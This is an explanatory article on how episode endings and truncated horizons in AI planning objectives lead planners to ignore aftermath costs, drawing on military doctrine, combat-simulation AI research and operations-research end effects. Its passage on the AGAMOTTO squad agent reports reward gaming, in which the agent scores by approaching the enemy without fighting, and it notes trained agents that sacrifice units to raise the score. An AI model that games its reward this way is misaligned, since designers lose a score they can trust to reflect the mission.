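# Episode boundaries and truncated horizons in AI planning objectives

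## How a planning objective comes to have an end

An AI planner is a program that compares possible courses of action and picks the one with the best score. The score comes from an objective, a rule that turns a predicted course of events into a number. Every objective covers some period of time. A chess program's objective runs to the end of the game. An objective for planning a military operation may run only until the fighting stops, in which case later events don't affect the score.

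Ending the objective when the game ends does no harm in chess, because nothing on the board matters after checkmate. After a war, however, a destroyed bridge or a minefield continues to cause deaths and expense for years, and a planner whose objective stops with the fighting ignores them when it ranks its plans. Aftermath costs are costs that result from combat decisions but occur after the fighting ends. Operations researchers use the general term "end effect" for the distortion that comes from leaving out such later consequences, in which the choice of where to cut off the horizon changes the plan.

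### Two plans for one city

Suppose that two plans would end the fighting in a city on the same day. Plan F wrecks the city's power grid and causes 100 units of losses in combat. Plan S spares the grid, which makes the fighting harder, and causes 140. After the fighting, Plan F leads to another 10 units of losses a month from running generators, failed water pumps, hospital deaths and repairs, while Plan S leads to 2. These monthly losses continue for 120 months under both plans. The numbers are invented, and any real staff would find it hard to combine lives, money and damage into a single unit, as this example does.

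| Scoring stops | Cost of Plan F | Cost of Plan S | Cheaper plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the end of combat | 100 | 140 | F |
| 5 months later | 150 | 150 | neither |
| 12 months later | 220 | 164 | S |
| 120 months later | 1,300 | 380 | S |

Plan F has the lower total if scoring stops at the end of combat, with 100 units against 140 for Plan S, but scoring in full puts S at 380 and F at 1,300. Plan S is 40 units higher when combat ends and saves 8 units in each month afterward, so it catches up after five months and is the better plan under any objective that runs longer than that. The time it takes to catch up depends on the monthly saving. If Plan S saved only 0.4 units a month, it would need 100 months, and F would still be the better plan under an objective that counted the first five years of the aftermath.

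A planner that picks F on the combat score is doing myopic optimization, which means choosing or training actions on their near-term score alone. The wrecked grid is then a side effect, a change to the world that the objective neither rewards nor penalizes. The example assumes that a month of misery for the city's residents counts on the same scale as losses to the attacking force. Whose harm to count is a separate decision from how long to count it, and either decision can be wrong.

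### States, actions and returns

Most of the vocabulary for such problems comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, improves by trial and error from numerical scores. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the units stand and which substations still work. An action is a choice open to the agent in that state. After each action, the environment, usually a simulation, moves to a new state and returns a single number, the reward. A cost is a negative reward. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state.

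An episode is one run of a task, from its starting state to the point where scoring stops. *Gymnasium* (Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source library of the same name that gives learning programs a standard way to connect to simulated environments. The "reset" command puts the environment in its initial state and begins an episode. The "step" command carries out one action, then returns the agent's next observation and the reward. Only "step" moves the simulation forward, so an agent's whole experience is what "step" returns between one reset and the next.

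The planner tries to maximize the return, the sum of the rewards. If the objective counts $T$ steps, the return is

$$G = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

and $T$ is the horizon: how far ahead the objective counts consequences. To put the two plans in this form, let the whole of the fighting be step 1 and each month after it one further step. For Plan F, $r_1$ is −100 and every later reward is −10. For Plan S, $r_1$ is −140 and every later reward is −2. With $T = 1$ the returns are −100 and −140, and F is the better plan. With $T = 121$ they are −1,300 and −380. The two plans and the world are the same in both calculations, and only $T$ has changed.

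The other common form is the discounted return,

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \gamma^3 r_4 + \dots$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward or cost once for each time step it lies in the future. This sum can run forever and still come to a finite total. If no single reward is larger than $R$ in size, the total cannot exceed $R/(1-\gamma)$, which is much of the reason that theorists like it. A discounted objective has no last step. Its horizon fades, quickly or slowly depending on the factor, and designers often combine the two forms, so that the later rewards shrink and then stop altogether.

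One more term ties the others together. The value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect from there onward if it follows a given policy $\pi$:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\,[\,G \mid \text{start in } s\,]$$

On the day the fighting ends, the city has a true value of −1,200 under Plan F (120 months at −10) and −240 under Plan S. A designer who does not want to simulate ten years of aftermath can give the final state a terminal value, a number that represents everything expected to follow. An objective that stops at the end of combat in effect sets this terminal value to zero under both plans.

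### Termination and truncation

An episode terminates when the task reaches a terminal state, after which no further reward or cost counts. A time limit truncates an episode by ending it while the task could still continue.

OpenAI Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, did not clearly separate termination from truncation, but Towers and colleagues do in Gymnasium. They note that theorists commonly assume an agent can act indefinitely, whereas researchers have finite time to run a simulation. Gymnasium therefore limits the number of steps, and its functional version has a separate function that checks whether a state is terminal. An engineer has to write this function, which is included for practical reasons and has no counterpart in the classical mathematical model of states, actions, observations, rewards and the rules that connect them.

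In the pure theory, an episode ends in a state that the agent can never leave and where the reward is zero at every later step. This is convenient, but it also amounts to a factual claim about what comes next, which is true for a finished game of chess but wrong by 10 units a month for a city with no electricity.

Labeling the end of an episode as termination or truncation can greatly change how an agent should act. Suppose an agent has to complete a set number of laps as fast as possible. If crossing the line on the last lap is termination, the agent should drive for exactly that many laps, and it loses nothing if the car is bound to crash just past the line. If the last lap ends in truncation, the agent has reason to drive as though the race continued, which makes it slower over the laps that count and safer near the end. This is because learning code sets the value after a terminal state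 to zero, but after a truncation it uses an estimate of the final state's value.

The end of combat doesn't fit neatly as either a termination or a truncation. It depends on the state of the world rather than a time limit, so a programmer will naturally code it as a termination. But the harm continues afterward, as it does after a truncation. If the programmer codes the ceasefire as a terminal state, the objective leaves out later harm, such as that from a wrecked power grid.

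Truncation is easier to recognize in a military setting. The Air Command and Staff College's *Joint Campaigning JC5520 Syllabus* (2026) describes a course for US officers in which students simulate their plan for an air operation and brief the air commander after two days of execution. They report what happened and recommend changes to the plan. The recommendations make sense only because the campaign is unfinished, and everyone in the room knows that the timetable stopped it.

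### Where four kinds of planner get their horizon

Classic game-playing programs use tree search. The program lists the actions available now, then the actions available after each of those, and so on, forming a tree. With ten options at each step, there are a million sequences six steps deep and a trillion sequences twelve steps deep. The designer therefore sets a depth limit, and the program scores the states at that depth with a formula that serves as a terminal value. The horizon depends mostly on how much computing time is available.

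A reinforcement-learning agent's training episodes and any discount factor determine its horizon. If those episodes end at the ceasefire, the agent never receives a reward from the months that follow. In its experience, the only difference between the city with a grid and the city without one is that the second was easier to take. Longer training only makes the agent more reliable at finding Plan F.

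Engineers who run chemical plants or steer vehicles often use receding-horizon control, also known as model predictive control. The controller works out the best plan over a fixed window, carries out only the first step, moves the window forward by one step and calculates again. This partly avoids the problem because the window never reaches a last step, but recalculating can correct only mistakes that the controller can still undo. If the window covers the fighting and the three months after it, Plan F scores 130 and Plan S scores 146. The controller begins Plan F because the lower score is better, and by the time the fourth and fifth months enter the window, the grid is already in ruins. If the window reaches six months past the fighting, Plan F scores 160 and Plan S scores 152, so the controller picks Plan S.

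With a language model, the objective may be a sentence that specifies no horizon $T$, such as "end the fighting in the city at the lowest cost". How far ahead the model counts then depends on what it includes in "cost", which may vary between models or between runs of the same model. The software around the model usually also caps the number of turns or the amount of text, which works like a truncation. The person who writes the instruction can state a horizon, for example by asking for costs to residents over ten years. This makes the intention clear but doesn't guarantee that the model has added up the costs over the whole period.

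A planning horizon can reasonably come from a computing budget, an episode, a window or a choice of wording, but none of these is related to how long a city goes without reliable electricity.

### The end of an operation in military doctrine

Armed forces define endings in their doctrine, the official guidance on how to plan and conduct operations. NATO's main text on planning is *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (AJP-5), whose current version, Edition B, dates from 17 June 2026. It defines the end state as a statement, made at the political-strategic level, of the conditions for "an acceptable concluding situation". The North Atlantic Council, the alliance's highest political body, would probably issue this statement, which should exist well before any forces are committed. The situation it describes has to be favourable and "self-regulating", which presumably means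 that it holds without the alliance there to support it.

In this literature, termination is a process. NATO treats it together with transition, the handover to whoever comes next, and in most cases the two involve mutually accepted terms and a lasting settlement. The process includes stabilisation and reconstruction, and in AJP-5 much of it can take place after hostilities end. Military force cannot complete it without political action and diplomatic and economic means. This differs greatly from the use of the word in machine learning, where Gymnasium, for example, defines termination as a signal at a single step.

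A military operation's termination criteria are the conditions that must hold before it ends. The political-strategic level defines them, and the strategic commander uses them to plan the transition and the withdrawal of forces from the theatre. Operational and tactical headquarters then write them into their own plans and periodically measure progress against them. Commanders are also supposed to keep checking whether the original end state and criteria are still valid and attainable. A terminal-state function has no equivalent review and applies the same test at every step until somebody rewrites it.

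American doctrine is broadly similar. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, as the keystone document of their planning series, and the Air Command and Staff College assigned the 1 July 2025 edition to its students in early 2026. In its 2010s editions, the Pentagon's dictionary of military terms defined the end state as the set of conditions required to achieve the commander's objectives. It defined termination criteria as standards, approved by the President or the Secretary of Defense, that an operation must meet before it can conclude. The American end state thus depends on the commander's objectives, whereas NATO's is political from the start. Under both doctrines, someone above the commander in the field decides when to stop, and a halt in the shooting does not settle that decision.

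The college's syllabus also borrows the strategist Everett Dolman's distinction between tactics, which aims at a favourable culmination, and strategy, which aims at a favourable continuation. The syllabus gives operational planning the job of reconciling the two. In reinforcement learning terms, a tactical problem has a terminal state and a strategic one does not. A planner built for tactical problems can be excellent at them and still give bad advice on strategic ones.

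A military planner would most likely be built with the narrower ending because a program can check it. Under NATO's scheme, actions produce effects, effects add up to decisive conditions, and these lead to objectives and then to the end state. AJP-5's examples of objectives include seizing a piece of terrain and neutralising an enemy force. Both are easy to code because a combat simulator already tracks who holds the ground and how many enemy units can still fight. An end state such as "a favourable, self-regulating situation" is harder to code. The simulator would need to represent whether the water runs, whether people accept the settlement and whether the local police can keep order, and there is little reason to include these in a simulator made for combat. So an engineer who needs a yes or no at every step tests whether the objectives have been met and uses that in place of the end state.

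An objective that counts enemy units destroyed can reverse the advice in military doctrine. AJP-5 tells commanders to pass up a short-term opportunity when that is necessary to preserve an operational objective, and adds that it may be right to let a fleeing enemy escape to protect a population or prevent lawlessness. Under the unit count, letting the enemy escape is simply a loss. Commanders also have some freedom to depart from doctrine. Since 2019 the Joint Chiefs of Staff have described joint doctrine as official advice, with the commander's judgment paramount in all situations. A program that maximizes a return cannot set aside a badly drawn objective in this way unless its designers build in that ability.

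Better tests that a machine can check include "no attacks in the city for thirty days" and "the grid has delivered four-fifths of its pre-war power for six months". The second is much closer to what NATO means by an end state, though it need not match it exactly. NATO's end state is itself a condition for leaving, and the alliance might well meet it long before month 120, leaving the city to pay the remaining bills. That would hardly matter for the two plans here, since any ending more than five months after the ceasefire favours S. But a planner can use the power test only if its simulation covers those months and somebody has supplied the figures of 10 and 2.

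## What AI systems for military planning are scored on

AGAMOTTO (Corbett, 2026) is a prototype from the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point that plans fights between squads of about ten soldiers. It is meant for junior leaders, who may have only a few hours to turn an order into a plan and have no simulator to test it on. AGAMOTTO takes the mission and the positions of both sides from the Tactical Assault Kit, a planning app that US forces already use, and rebuilds the situation in a combat simulator. It can then either play back the leader's own plan or generate a course of action, the military term for one candidate plan, by training a reinforcement-learning agent on that particular fight.

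### The squad attack in AGAMOTTO

Corbett tested the system on a simulated copy of Razish, a mock village at the Army's National Training Center in California. One friendly squad faces one enemy squad, and both have only small arms. The mission is an "attack to destroy", which requires the leader to make the enemy force ineffective, usually by reducing its numbers. The agent learns through Soft Actor-Critic, a trial-and-error algorithm with a built-in incentive to explore, while the simulator runs at fifty times normal speed. Its only inputs are its own position and the position of its objective. It learns from these rewards:

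| Event | Reward | Effect on the episode |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy squad killed | +5 | Ends in success |
| Friendly squad killed | −5 | Ends in failure |
| One enemy soldier killed | +0.45 | Continues |
| One friendly soldier killed | −0.50 | Continues |
| Decision that brings the squad closer to the enemy | +0.002 | Continues |
| Decision that takes it farther away | −0.0008 | Continues |
| Collision with an obstacle | −0.002 | Continues |
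| 5,000 steps reached | 0 | Ends |

An episode terminates when either squad is destroyed. Reaching the step limit truncates the episode without penalty, so a squad that never finds the enemy scores better than one destroyed in the attempt.

The table has no entry for civilians, damaged buildings, ammunition, wounded soldiers, prisoners, or the squad's position when the last enemy dies. That position would matter if a second enemy squad were coming down the road. Most of these omissions do little harm in the present simulation, where the soldiers can't enter buildings or call for artillery. They would matter more in a later version with artillery, which the simulator can already represent on a small scale. Shelling a house with three enemy soldiers inside would then earn 1.35 points, with no deduction for the house. Adding a row for houses might not be enough, because an agent that receives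 only two positions can't distinguish an occupied house from an empty one.

Early results were poor. Training took under four hours, within the six that Corbett allows for a usable answer, and the average return in the baseline version settled at 7.75. In those episodes the squad killed nobody and lost nobody. When nobody dies, the only positive reward available is the 0.002 for moving closer to the enemy. If the agent makes one decision per step, this reward can add up to 10 points over an episode. A perfect win is worth about 9.5 points, plus whatever the squad earned on the way, but it ends the episode, so the squad can't earn any more. A win in which four friendly soldiers die is worth 7.5.

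Corbett thinks the algorithm very likely settled too early on a mediocre route. The rewards probably contributed, since approaching the enemy for a whole episode earned about as much as beating them and carried no risk. The score therefore did not match the mission even within the episode, leaving aside the aftermath. Corbett also describes small penalties at each step to encourage speed, but the table lists none for time alone. Of the five versions Corbett trained, only the one without rewards for individual deaths killed any enemies. It averaged one kill and half a loss per episode, which was still short of success.

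Corbett's proposed remedy, so far untested, is to start the agent from the leader's own plan and let it improve that plan using the same rewards. This could bring in some of the leader's judgment, such as a detour that keeps the fight away from houses. But if the detour earns nothing in the table, the agent might remove it as an inefficiency.

### Scores in other combat simulators

The Army Research Laboratory has worked longer on TigerClaw, a simulated brigade attack across a dry riverbed. In *On games and simulators as a platform for development of artificial intelligence*, Goecks, Waytowich and colleagues (2021) built it first in the commercial strategy game StarCraft II and then in OpSim, a military simulator that connects to the Army's command software. Researchers at the Naval Postgraduate School use Atlatl, a deliberately simple game played on a hexagonal grid. In *A Hierarchical Hybrid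 AI Approach*, Black and Darken (2025) trained agents to command six or nine units in Atlatl. *BVR Sim* (2026) describes an environment for air combat beyond visual range.

| System | Score | When an episode ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| TigerClaw in StarCraft II | +10 for crossing the riverbed or destroying an enemy unit; −10 for retreating across it or losing a unit | End of the battle | About 625 steps |
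| TigerClaw in OpSim | 1 point per unit destroyed and 0.5 per unit damaged, positive for enemy units and negative for friendly ones; −0.01 per kilometer from the goal at every step | End of the scenario | About 8 hours of simulated time |
| Atlatl | Damage dealt minus damage taken; 24 points per phase for holding the only city, or 12 for each of two | After 40 phases | 20 turns per side |
| BVR Sim | Weighted sum of terms for position, missiles, survival, winning and others | When the engagement is over, all the learning aircraft are lost, or time runs out | The user sets the limit |

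*Learning to Guide Multiple Heterogeneous Actors from a Single Human Demonstration* (Waytowich, Hare and colleagues, 2022) reports training runs of 70 million steps, or about 112,000 battles, which gives the figure of 625 steps per battle. In the paper's account of TigerClaw, the enemy occupies a neutral city. The city's condition doesn't affect the score, so a TigerClaw agent choosing between Plan F and Plan S would compare only the ground crossed and the units destroyed on each side. The training method starts the agent near the end of a battle that a human has already played, then moves the starting point back as the agent improves, without ever moving the end later.

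Agents learn to limit losses when the designer counts them in the score. In OpSim, a program that follows doctrinal rules lost about 4 units per battle, while the trained agent of Goecks and colleagues lost 0.4. It did this by sending only its most lethal vehicles into the fight and keeping weaker units away. OpSim can rank plans by how much ammunition and fuel they use, but the agent's reward includes neither, so its training did not reward saving them. Goecks and colleagues warn that such agents will sacrifice units if that raises the score at the end of the scenario. They penalize losses for this reason, but report that the penalty is hard to balance against the other goals.

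Atlatl comes closest to rewarding a lasting condition. A side that held the only city for all 40 phases would earn 960 points, compared with 900 for destroying nine enemy units. But the city is just a hexagon that belongs to whichever side last moved a unit onto it, even after the unit leaves. *Scaling Intelligent Agents in Combat Simulations for Wargaming* (2024) describes holding urban areas as a surrogate for all operations to seize and hold ground. A ruined city earns the same points as an intact one, and no points are awarded after phase 40.

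Black and Darken also add a 25-point bonus in the final state, which they say discourages units from moving into enemy range on the last turn. It isn't obvious why this works, since their formula includes the bonus however the units moved.

### Planning tools built on language models

Language models can write a course of action without being trained on a combat score. *WARBENCH* (2026), a benchmark for language models in military decisions, finds that researchers still evaluate such systems mostly by tactical success. It warns that optimizing only for enemy casualties or captured territory risks repeating old fallacies about winning by attrition.

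COA-GPT, another Army Research Laboratory system, takes its objective from a written prompt. Goecks and Waytowich (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo a mission for TigerClaw: cross the river, destroy all hostile forces and seize an objective in the far corner of the map. They also instructed the model to explain why each course of action is feasible, acceptable, suitable and distinguishable from the others. A plan is acceptable if it balances cost and risk with the advantage gained, but the prompt doesn't define cost or give a period over which to count it.

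Goecks and Waytowich used numerical measures only when testing the plans. They ran each plan in StarCraft II and recorded the TigerClaw score and the casualties on both sides. The best version of COA-GPT, which received human comments on its drafts, scored 3.4% below a human expert, though COA-GPT's plans lost more friendly units than the other methods did. The comments were tactical, such as sending the aircraft against the enemy's aircraft. A commander could also have typed "keep the power station standing", and the model might have complied, but doing so would not have raised the TigerClaw score.

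COA-GPT was taken to a large Army exercise in California in July 2026. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes faster planning and a way for leaders to convey their intent by drawing on a shared map, but gives no numerical objective.

Thunderforge serves much larger staffs. In March 2025 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's link to Silicon Valley, awarded the prototype contract to Scale AI. DefenseScoop (2025) named the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe as the first users. Breaking Defense's *AI for war plans* (2025) says its purpose is to speed up large-scale military planning. The contract announcement, which MeriTalk quotes, promises AI agents that "simulate wargaming and planning scenarios and refine proposed courses of action". None of these accounts includes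 a score, a stopping rule or a planning horizon. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's research center CSET, complains more broadly that public discussion of decision-support AI has relied on mostly vague notions of how armed forces might use it.

The contractor, Scale AI, has come closer to naming an objective. Its paper on what it calls agentic warfare describes systems that run millions of simulations, "optimizing precise courses of action to maximize the probability of victory". This is the company's vision, and Thunderforge may compute something else. Taken literally, the objective gives a return of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, and ignores everything afterward. Plans F and S would tie if both were certain to win. But if sparing the grid lowered the chance of victory by even one percentage point, F would score higher, whatever happened over the next 120 months.

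Researchers have also tried to write a general score for plans of many kinds. Vidra, Kapanova and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Course-of-Action Generation*, rate synthetic plans by

$$q = 0.5e - 0.3c - 0.2r$$

where $e$ is effectiveness, $c$ is cost and $r$ is risk. The same weights apply to an attack on air defenses, an urban stability operation and a humanitarian evacuation, although success in the last two depends much more on what happens to civilians. Vidra and colleagues present this as a small research benchmark and stress that it is not an operational planner.

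They also found a bug in their program. Each scenario had a field for the framing of the mission, but at first this field had no effect on the plans, so a test of whether framing mattered returned exactly zero until they fixed the bug. A staff could make the same mistake with an end state by writing it into the file but leaving it out of everything the program computes.

### How staffs compare courses of action

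When a planning tool has no numerical objective, the prompt and the staff's own criteria serve as its objective. Under NATO's planning doctrine, AJP-5, staffs test each draft course of action for viability before comparing it with others. The plan must be possible with the time, space and resources available, and it must accomplish the mission. It should also be complete, follow doctrine and differ enough from the alternatives to give the commander a real choice. The staff must adjust or reject any plan that fails a test.

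Staff also test a plan for acceptability, asking whether its likely achievements are worth the forces deployed, resources spent, casualties, collateral effects, societal impact and likely media reaction. This list covers much more than the reward in any of the combat simulators. A wrecked power grid counts as a collateral effect or societal impact, but the test doesn't specify a time period, so one staff officer might count the first week without electricity and another the first ten years.

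The staff then compare the surviving plans against the commander's chosen criteria and the enemy's most likely and most dangerous responses. They can describe each plan in free text, label it good, medium or bad, give it a number, rank the plans, or mark each one plus, zero or minus. Under AJP-5, they should use the same criteria and weights for every plan. They then recommend the plan most likely to achieve the objectives within the commander's risk tolerance and at acceptable human, material and financial costs.

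This rule maximizes the probability of success subject to a limit on cost. Suppose that Plan F has a 90% chance of achieving the objectives and Plan S has 85%, and that the commander will accept up to 500 units of cost. If the staff count costs only to the end of combat, F costs 100 and S costs 140. Both are within the limit, so the staff recommend F. If they count all 120 months, F costs 1,300 and exceeds the limit, while S stays within it, so they recommend S. With a limit of 1,500, both plans would be acceptable over the full period, and the staff would recommend F again. Counting the aftermath therefore changes the recommendation only if the limit is low enough to exclude the plan with the higher full cost.

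A commander can avoid this by making long-term damage a selection criterion, so that causing less of it counts in a plan's favor even when both plans are acceptable. The commander can also merge two plans or order a new one. Under AJP-5, wargaming results provide information about risks and opportunities but can't by themselves validate a plan or rule it out. A language-model tool could follow the same procedure. COA-GPT's prompt already includes most of the viability tests, and one more sentence could add AJP-5's list of costs and the number of months to count them over.

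### Short objectives within a longer plan

A squad attack is a subtask of a larger operation, so it would be unreasonable to expect the squad's planner to account for ten years of electricity. Higher headquarters decide whether to fight in the village and which heavy weapons to allow, and those choices probably matter far more to the village than the squad's route through it. A leader with a few hours to plan also benefits from a simple objective that an agent can learn quickly. If a higher level accounts for the rest, an objective that ends with the firefight may be the right one for the squad.

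This only works if the higher level looks further ahead than the squad, and in existing two-level agents the higher level doesn't look beyond the end of the game. In Black and Darken's version of Atlatl, a learning manager sends groups of three units to different parts of the board, and scripts handle the moving and shooting. This arrangement plays better than scripts alone, with an average score of 490 against about −1, but the manager's reward still comes only from kills, losses and the city.

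Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games*, built a more elaborate system for MicroRTS, a small strategy game. One program, the strategist, issues commands such as "defense" or "heavy", which calls for heavy units, and a second program decides how each unit should act to carry them out. Each command has a deadline and a measurable test of success. The strategist reconsiders its commands during play and learns from whether it wins the game. Its horizon extends past the deadlines it sets but also ends with the game.

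The upper level could be wider. In the late 2000s DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, ran COMPOEX, a program that linked simulations of political, economic and social effects to help military and civilian leaders plan large campaigns. Goecks and colleagues group it with other early planning tools that were expensive to maintain because each new weapon or tactic required long manual work on the model. They turned to reinforcement learning partly to avoid that work, but they would still have to model a power grid.

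## Costs that fall after the last scored moment

A planner that stops scoring at the ceasefire picks Plan F because the score excludes the 120 months that follow. This happens because planners calculate a decision's value backward from the end of the episode.

### Calculating backward from zero

The standard method is dynamic programming, which breaks a long plan into single steps. The value of a state at step $t$ is the best available sum of the next reward and the value of the state after it:

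$$V_t(s) = \max_a\,[\,r(s,a) + V_{t+1}(s')\,]$$

Here $a$ is an action, $r(s,a)$ is its reward, and $s'$ is the state it leads to. Each value depends on a later one, so the calculation starts from the last one. When the objective counts $T$ steps, that value is $V_{T+1}(s) = 0$ for every state $s$.

In the running example, the fighting is step 1 and the objective ends there, so $V_2$ is zero whether or not the city has a power grid. At step 1, Plan F is worth −100 + 0 and Plan S is worth −140 + 0, so the planner picks F. With the true values of $V_2$, which are −1,200 for F and −240 for S, it would pick S.

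Dividing the fighting into thirty daily steps changes nothing. The values after day 30 are still zero, and the planner calculates each day's values from the next day's, so the costs of the later power cuts can't affect any decision. The planner would wreck the grid to save a single unit of combat losses. If it counted all 120 months, it would do so only to save more than 960 units, the difference between 1,200 and 240.

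A reinforcement-learning agent estimates these values from experience, and its estimates tend toward the same numbers because its learning code uses the same zero.

### A correct forecast that carries no weight

Suppose the planner's simulator tracks every substation and correctly forecasts ten years of power cuts under Plan F. The planner can therefore identify the final state that Plan F leads to, but its objective assigns zero value to every final state, so a better forecast would not change its choice. An officer who checked the planner's predictions against events would find them accurate, and might reasonably trust its advice more.

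The planner doesn't need to favor destruction either. Suppose a third plan spares the grid and also costs 100 units in combat. The planner gives it the same score as Plan F and breaks the tie by an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first plan on the list, whereas a hostile planner would choose F every time. But exact ties are rare, and heavy fire often lowers the attacker's own losses, so an indifferent planner may leave a city in much the same condition as a hostile one would.

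### End effects in operations research

Operations researchers have long dealt with the same problem in factories and power companies, where ignoring what happens after the horizon loses money. In a lot-sizing problem, for example, a factory decides how much to make in each batch. Larger batches reduce set-up costs but leave more stock to store. Fisher, Ramdas and Zheng (2001), in *Ending Inventory Valuation in Multiperiod Production Scheduling*, describe a common end effect in which the model runs the stock down to zero at its horizon. Because the factory keeps operating after that point, it then runs out of goods or pays for extra set-ups.

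Models used to plan when a firm should build new plant have a similar fault. Murphy and Soyster (1986), in *End effects in capacity expansion models with finite horizons*, point out that the firm outlasts the model's horizon, so the choice of horizon can bias the plan. They compare ways to reduce this bias, including one that R. C. Grinold had recently proposed.

In energy models, cut-offs often favor gas turbines over wind farms. A wind farm is expensive to build and cheap to run, and a gas turbine is the reverse. A model that buys a wind farm five years before its horizon may count the full price against only five years of cheap power. Ruiz Manuel, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain this bias in *Optimising for the long game*, a review of several decades of national energy studies, and note that a model's choices grow more short-sighted as it nears its horizon. They add that energy modelers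 rarely discuss the problem, although operations researchers have recognized it for decades. Plan F has the cost profile of a gas turbine, with a low initial price and a high monthly bill.

Walker (1995), in *Evaluating End Effects For Linear and Integer Programs Using Infinite-Horizon Linear Programming*, measured the error in two military planning models. The work was a doctoral dissertation at the Naval Postgraduate School. One of the models schedules courses at the Defense Language Institute, where most Arabic courses last 63 weeks and each needs two instructors. Walker compared a plan that looked only three years ahead with one that approximated an endless series of years:

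| Year | Instructors, three-year plan | Instructors, long-run plan | Running difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 188 | 160 | +28 |
| 2 | 168 | 188 | +8 |
| 3 | 166 | 188 | −14 |
| 4 | 230 | 194 | +22 |
| 5 | 214 | 200 | +36 |

By the end of its third year, the three-year plan had used 14 fewer instructor-years than the long-run plan. By the end of the fifth, it had used 36 more, or about 4% of the five-year total. The early saving came from starting as many courses as possible late in the third year, which left much of the teaching for the fourth. The horizon was short enough to distort even the first-year staffing level, which was 188 instructors instead of the long-run plan's 160.

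Walker's other model plans enlistments and promotions for the US Army. When Walker kept the enlistment decisions from an eight-year plan and optimized everything else over an endless future, the total cost rose by 3% under one approximation and 7% under another. These errors are fairly small, and they arose in organizations that can make up for much of a mistake by hiring or enlisting more people the following year.

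Energy storage is a more recent case, with almost the same arithmetic as the city's. Schmidt (2025), in *On long-duration storage, weather uncertainty and limited foresight*, models a European power system that stores hydrogen in underground salt caverns. Each month the operator weighs that month's costs against the expected costs of all later months, but the model sets all costs after the twelfth month to zero. Schmidt notes that without an extra condition the operator "would empty the storage greedily". Frölke, Prat and colleagues (2024), in *On the efficiency of energy markets with non-merchant storage*, find the same in electricity markets that schedule storage one window at a time. If nothing constrains the final level, the storage is certain to end each window at its minimum unless prices turn negative.

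Ikonen, Han and colleagues measured this cost in *Stochastic programming of energy system operations considering terminal energy storage levels*. They simulated a solar plant with a battery over 14 days in the summer of 2022, using sunshine data from Bavaria and German electricity prices, and planned 24 hours at a time. When leftover energy had no value, the planned charge fell to the battery's minimum by the end of each day, and in some scenarios the plant wasted sunlight it could have stored. Valuing the leftover energy at the next day's predicted peak price raised profits by 11.7% to 18.7%, depending on the size of the battery. Both methods tracked the battery's charge hour by hour, so the first had correctly predicted that the battery would end each day at its minimum charge.

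### When a cut-off does no harm

A planner can often stop planning at a finite horizon without losing anything. Under receding-horizon control, only the first decision has to be right, because the planner never acts on the distorted last part of its plan.

A forecast horizon is a planning horizon so distant that no information from beyond it can change the best first decision (Cheevaprawatdomrong, Schochetman and colleagues, 2005, *Solution and Forecast Horizons for Infinite Horizon Nonhomogeneous Markov Decision Processes*). *How long is long enough?* (Prat, Lusby and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple test of whether the horizon is long enough when operating a battery. The operator plans twice, once requiring the battery to end the horizon as empty as possible and once as full as possible. If both plans can leave the same charge at the end of the first day, the horizon is long enough for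 that day's decisions.

The required planning horizon varies a great deal. *On The Detection of Minimum Forecast Horizon For Real-Time Scheduling* (Ofoe, Wang and Wu, 2025) used Danish electricity prices to compare short rolling plans for a battery with a single 91-day plan. Looking 60 hours ahead reproduced every decision in the 91-day plan, while looking four hours ahead lost more than 40% of the profit. For a more efficient simulated battery that didn't leak charge, even 88 hours, the longest horizon tested, was not enough.

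Many optimal plans over long horizons resemble a long drive, in which the driver gets onto the highway, stays on it for most of the distance and leaves it near the destination. Mathematicians call this the turnpike property. *Turnpike in optimal control and beyond* (2025) describes how such a plan stays close to the best steady state except near its start and end. According to *On Turnpike and Dissipativity Properties of Continuous-Time Optimal Control Problems* (2015), the time the plan spends away from that state has a fixed upper limit, however long the horizon is. *Turnpike Properties in Optimal Control* (2020) uses the example of a fishery to show that the plan moves away from the steady state toward the end when the end condition doesn't match it.

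Bean and Smith (1984), in *Conditions for the Existence of Planning Horizons*, show that some finite plan has the same first decision as a best endless plan if the planner has a finite number of options at each decision, discounts later costs, and faces costs that eventually grow no faster than some fixed exponential rate. The planner may still not know how long that finite plan must be, and may be unable to find out from a limited forecast.

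When two first decisions are equally good, a finite forecast may not be enough to choose between them. Cheevaprawatdomrong and colleagues describe an owner who receives one offer per period for an asset and can sell it only once. They choose the numbers so that accepting a low offer and waiting for a high one are equally good. A slight change in the cost of holding the asset at any future date, however remote, then breaks the tie, so the owner cannot tell from any finite forecast what to do today. The wrong choice would lose little, though, because the two options are nearly equal.

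How far ahead a planner needs to look depends on how long the effects of its decisions last. Prat and colleagues found that storage that takes longer to fill and empty needs a longer horizon, and that leakage shortens the horizon. A leak gradually erases the effects of earlier decisions, so a planner can look less far ahead when those effects fade quickly.

Looking further ahead can make a plan worse, because distant forecasts are less reliable. In simulations of battery trading, *Mapping High-Performance Regions in Battery Scheduling across Data Uncertainty* (de-Miguel-Rodriguez, Vargunin and colleagues, 2026) found that the best horizon became shorter as forecasts became more uncertain. This finding is a poor reason for a combat planner to ignore the aftermath altogether, although the aftermath is certainly hard to predict. The battery planner deliberately treats every forecast as if it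 were certain, so errors in distant prices make its decisions worse. Electricity prices also rise and fall within a day, whereas a wrecked grid adds costs month after month. Uncertainty may still be a good reason to count two years of aftermath instead of thirty.

### Whether war meets the conditions

A fairly short horizon is enough to choose between the two plans in the running example. A planner that looks six months past the ceasefire makes the same choice as one that looks ten years past it, provided the later months don't start to favor F.

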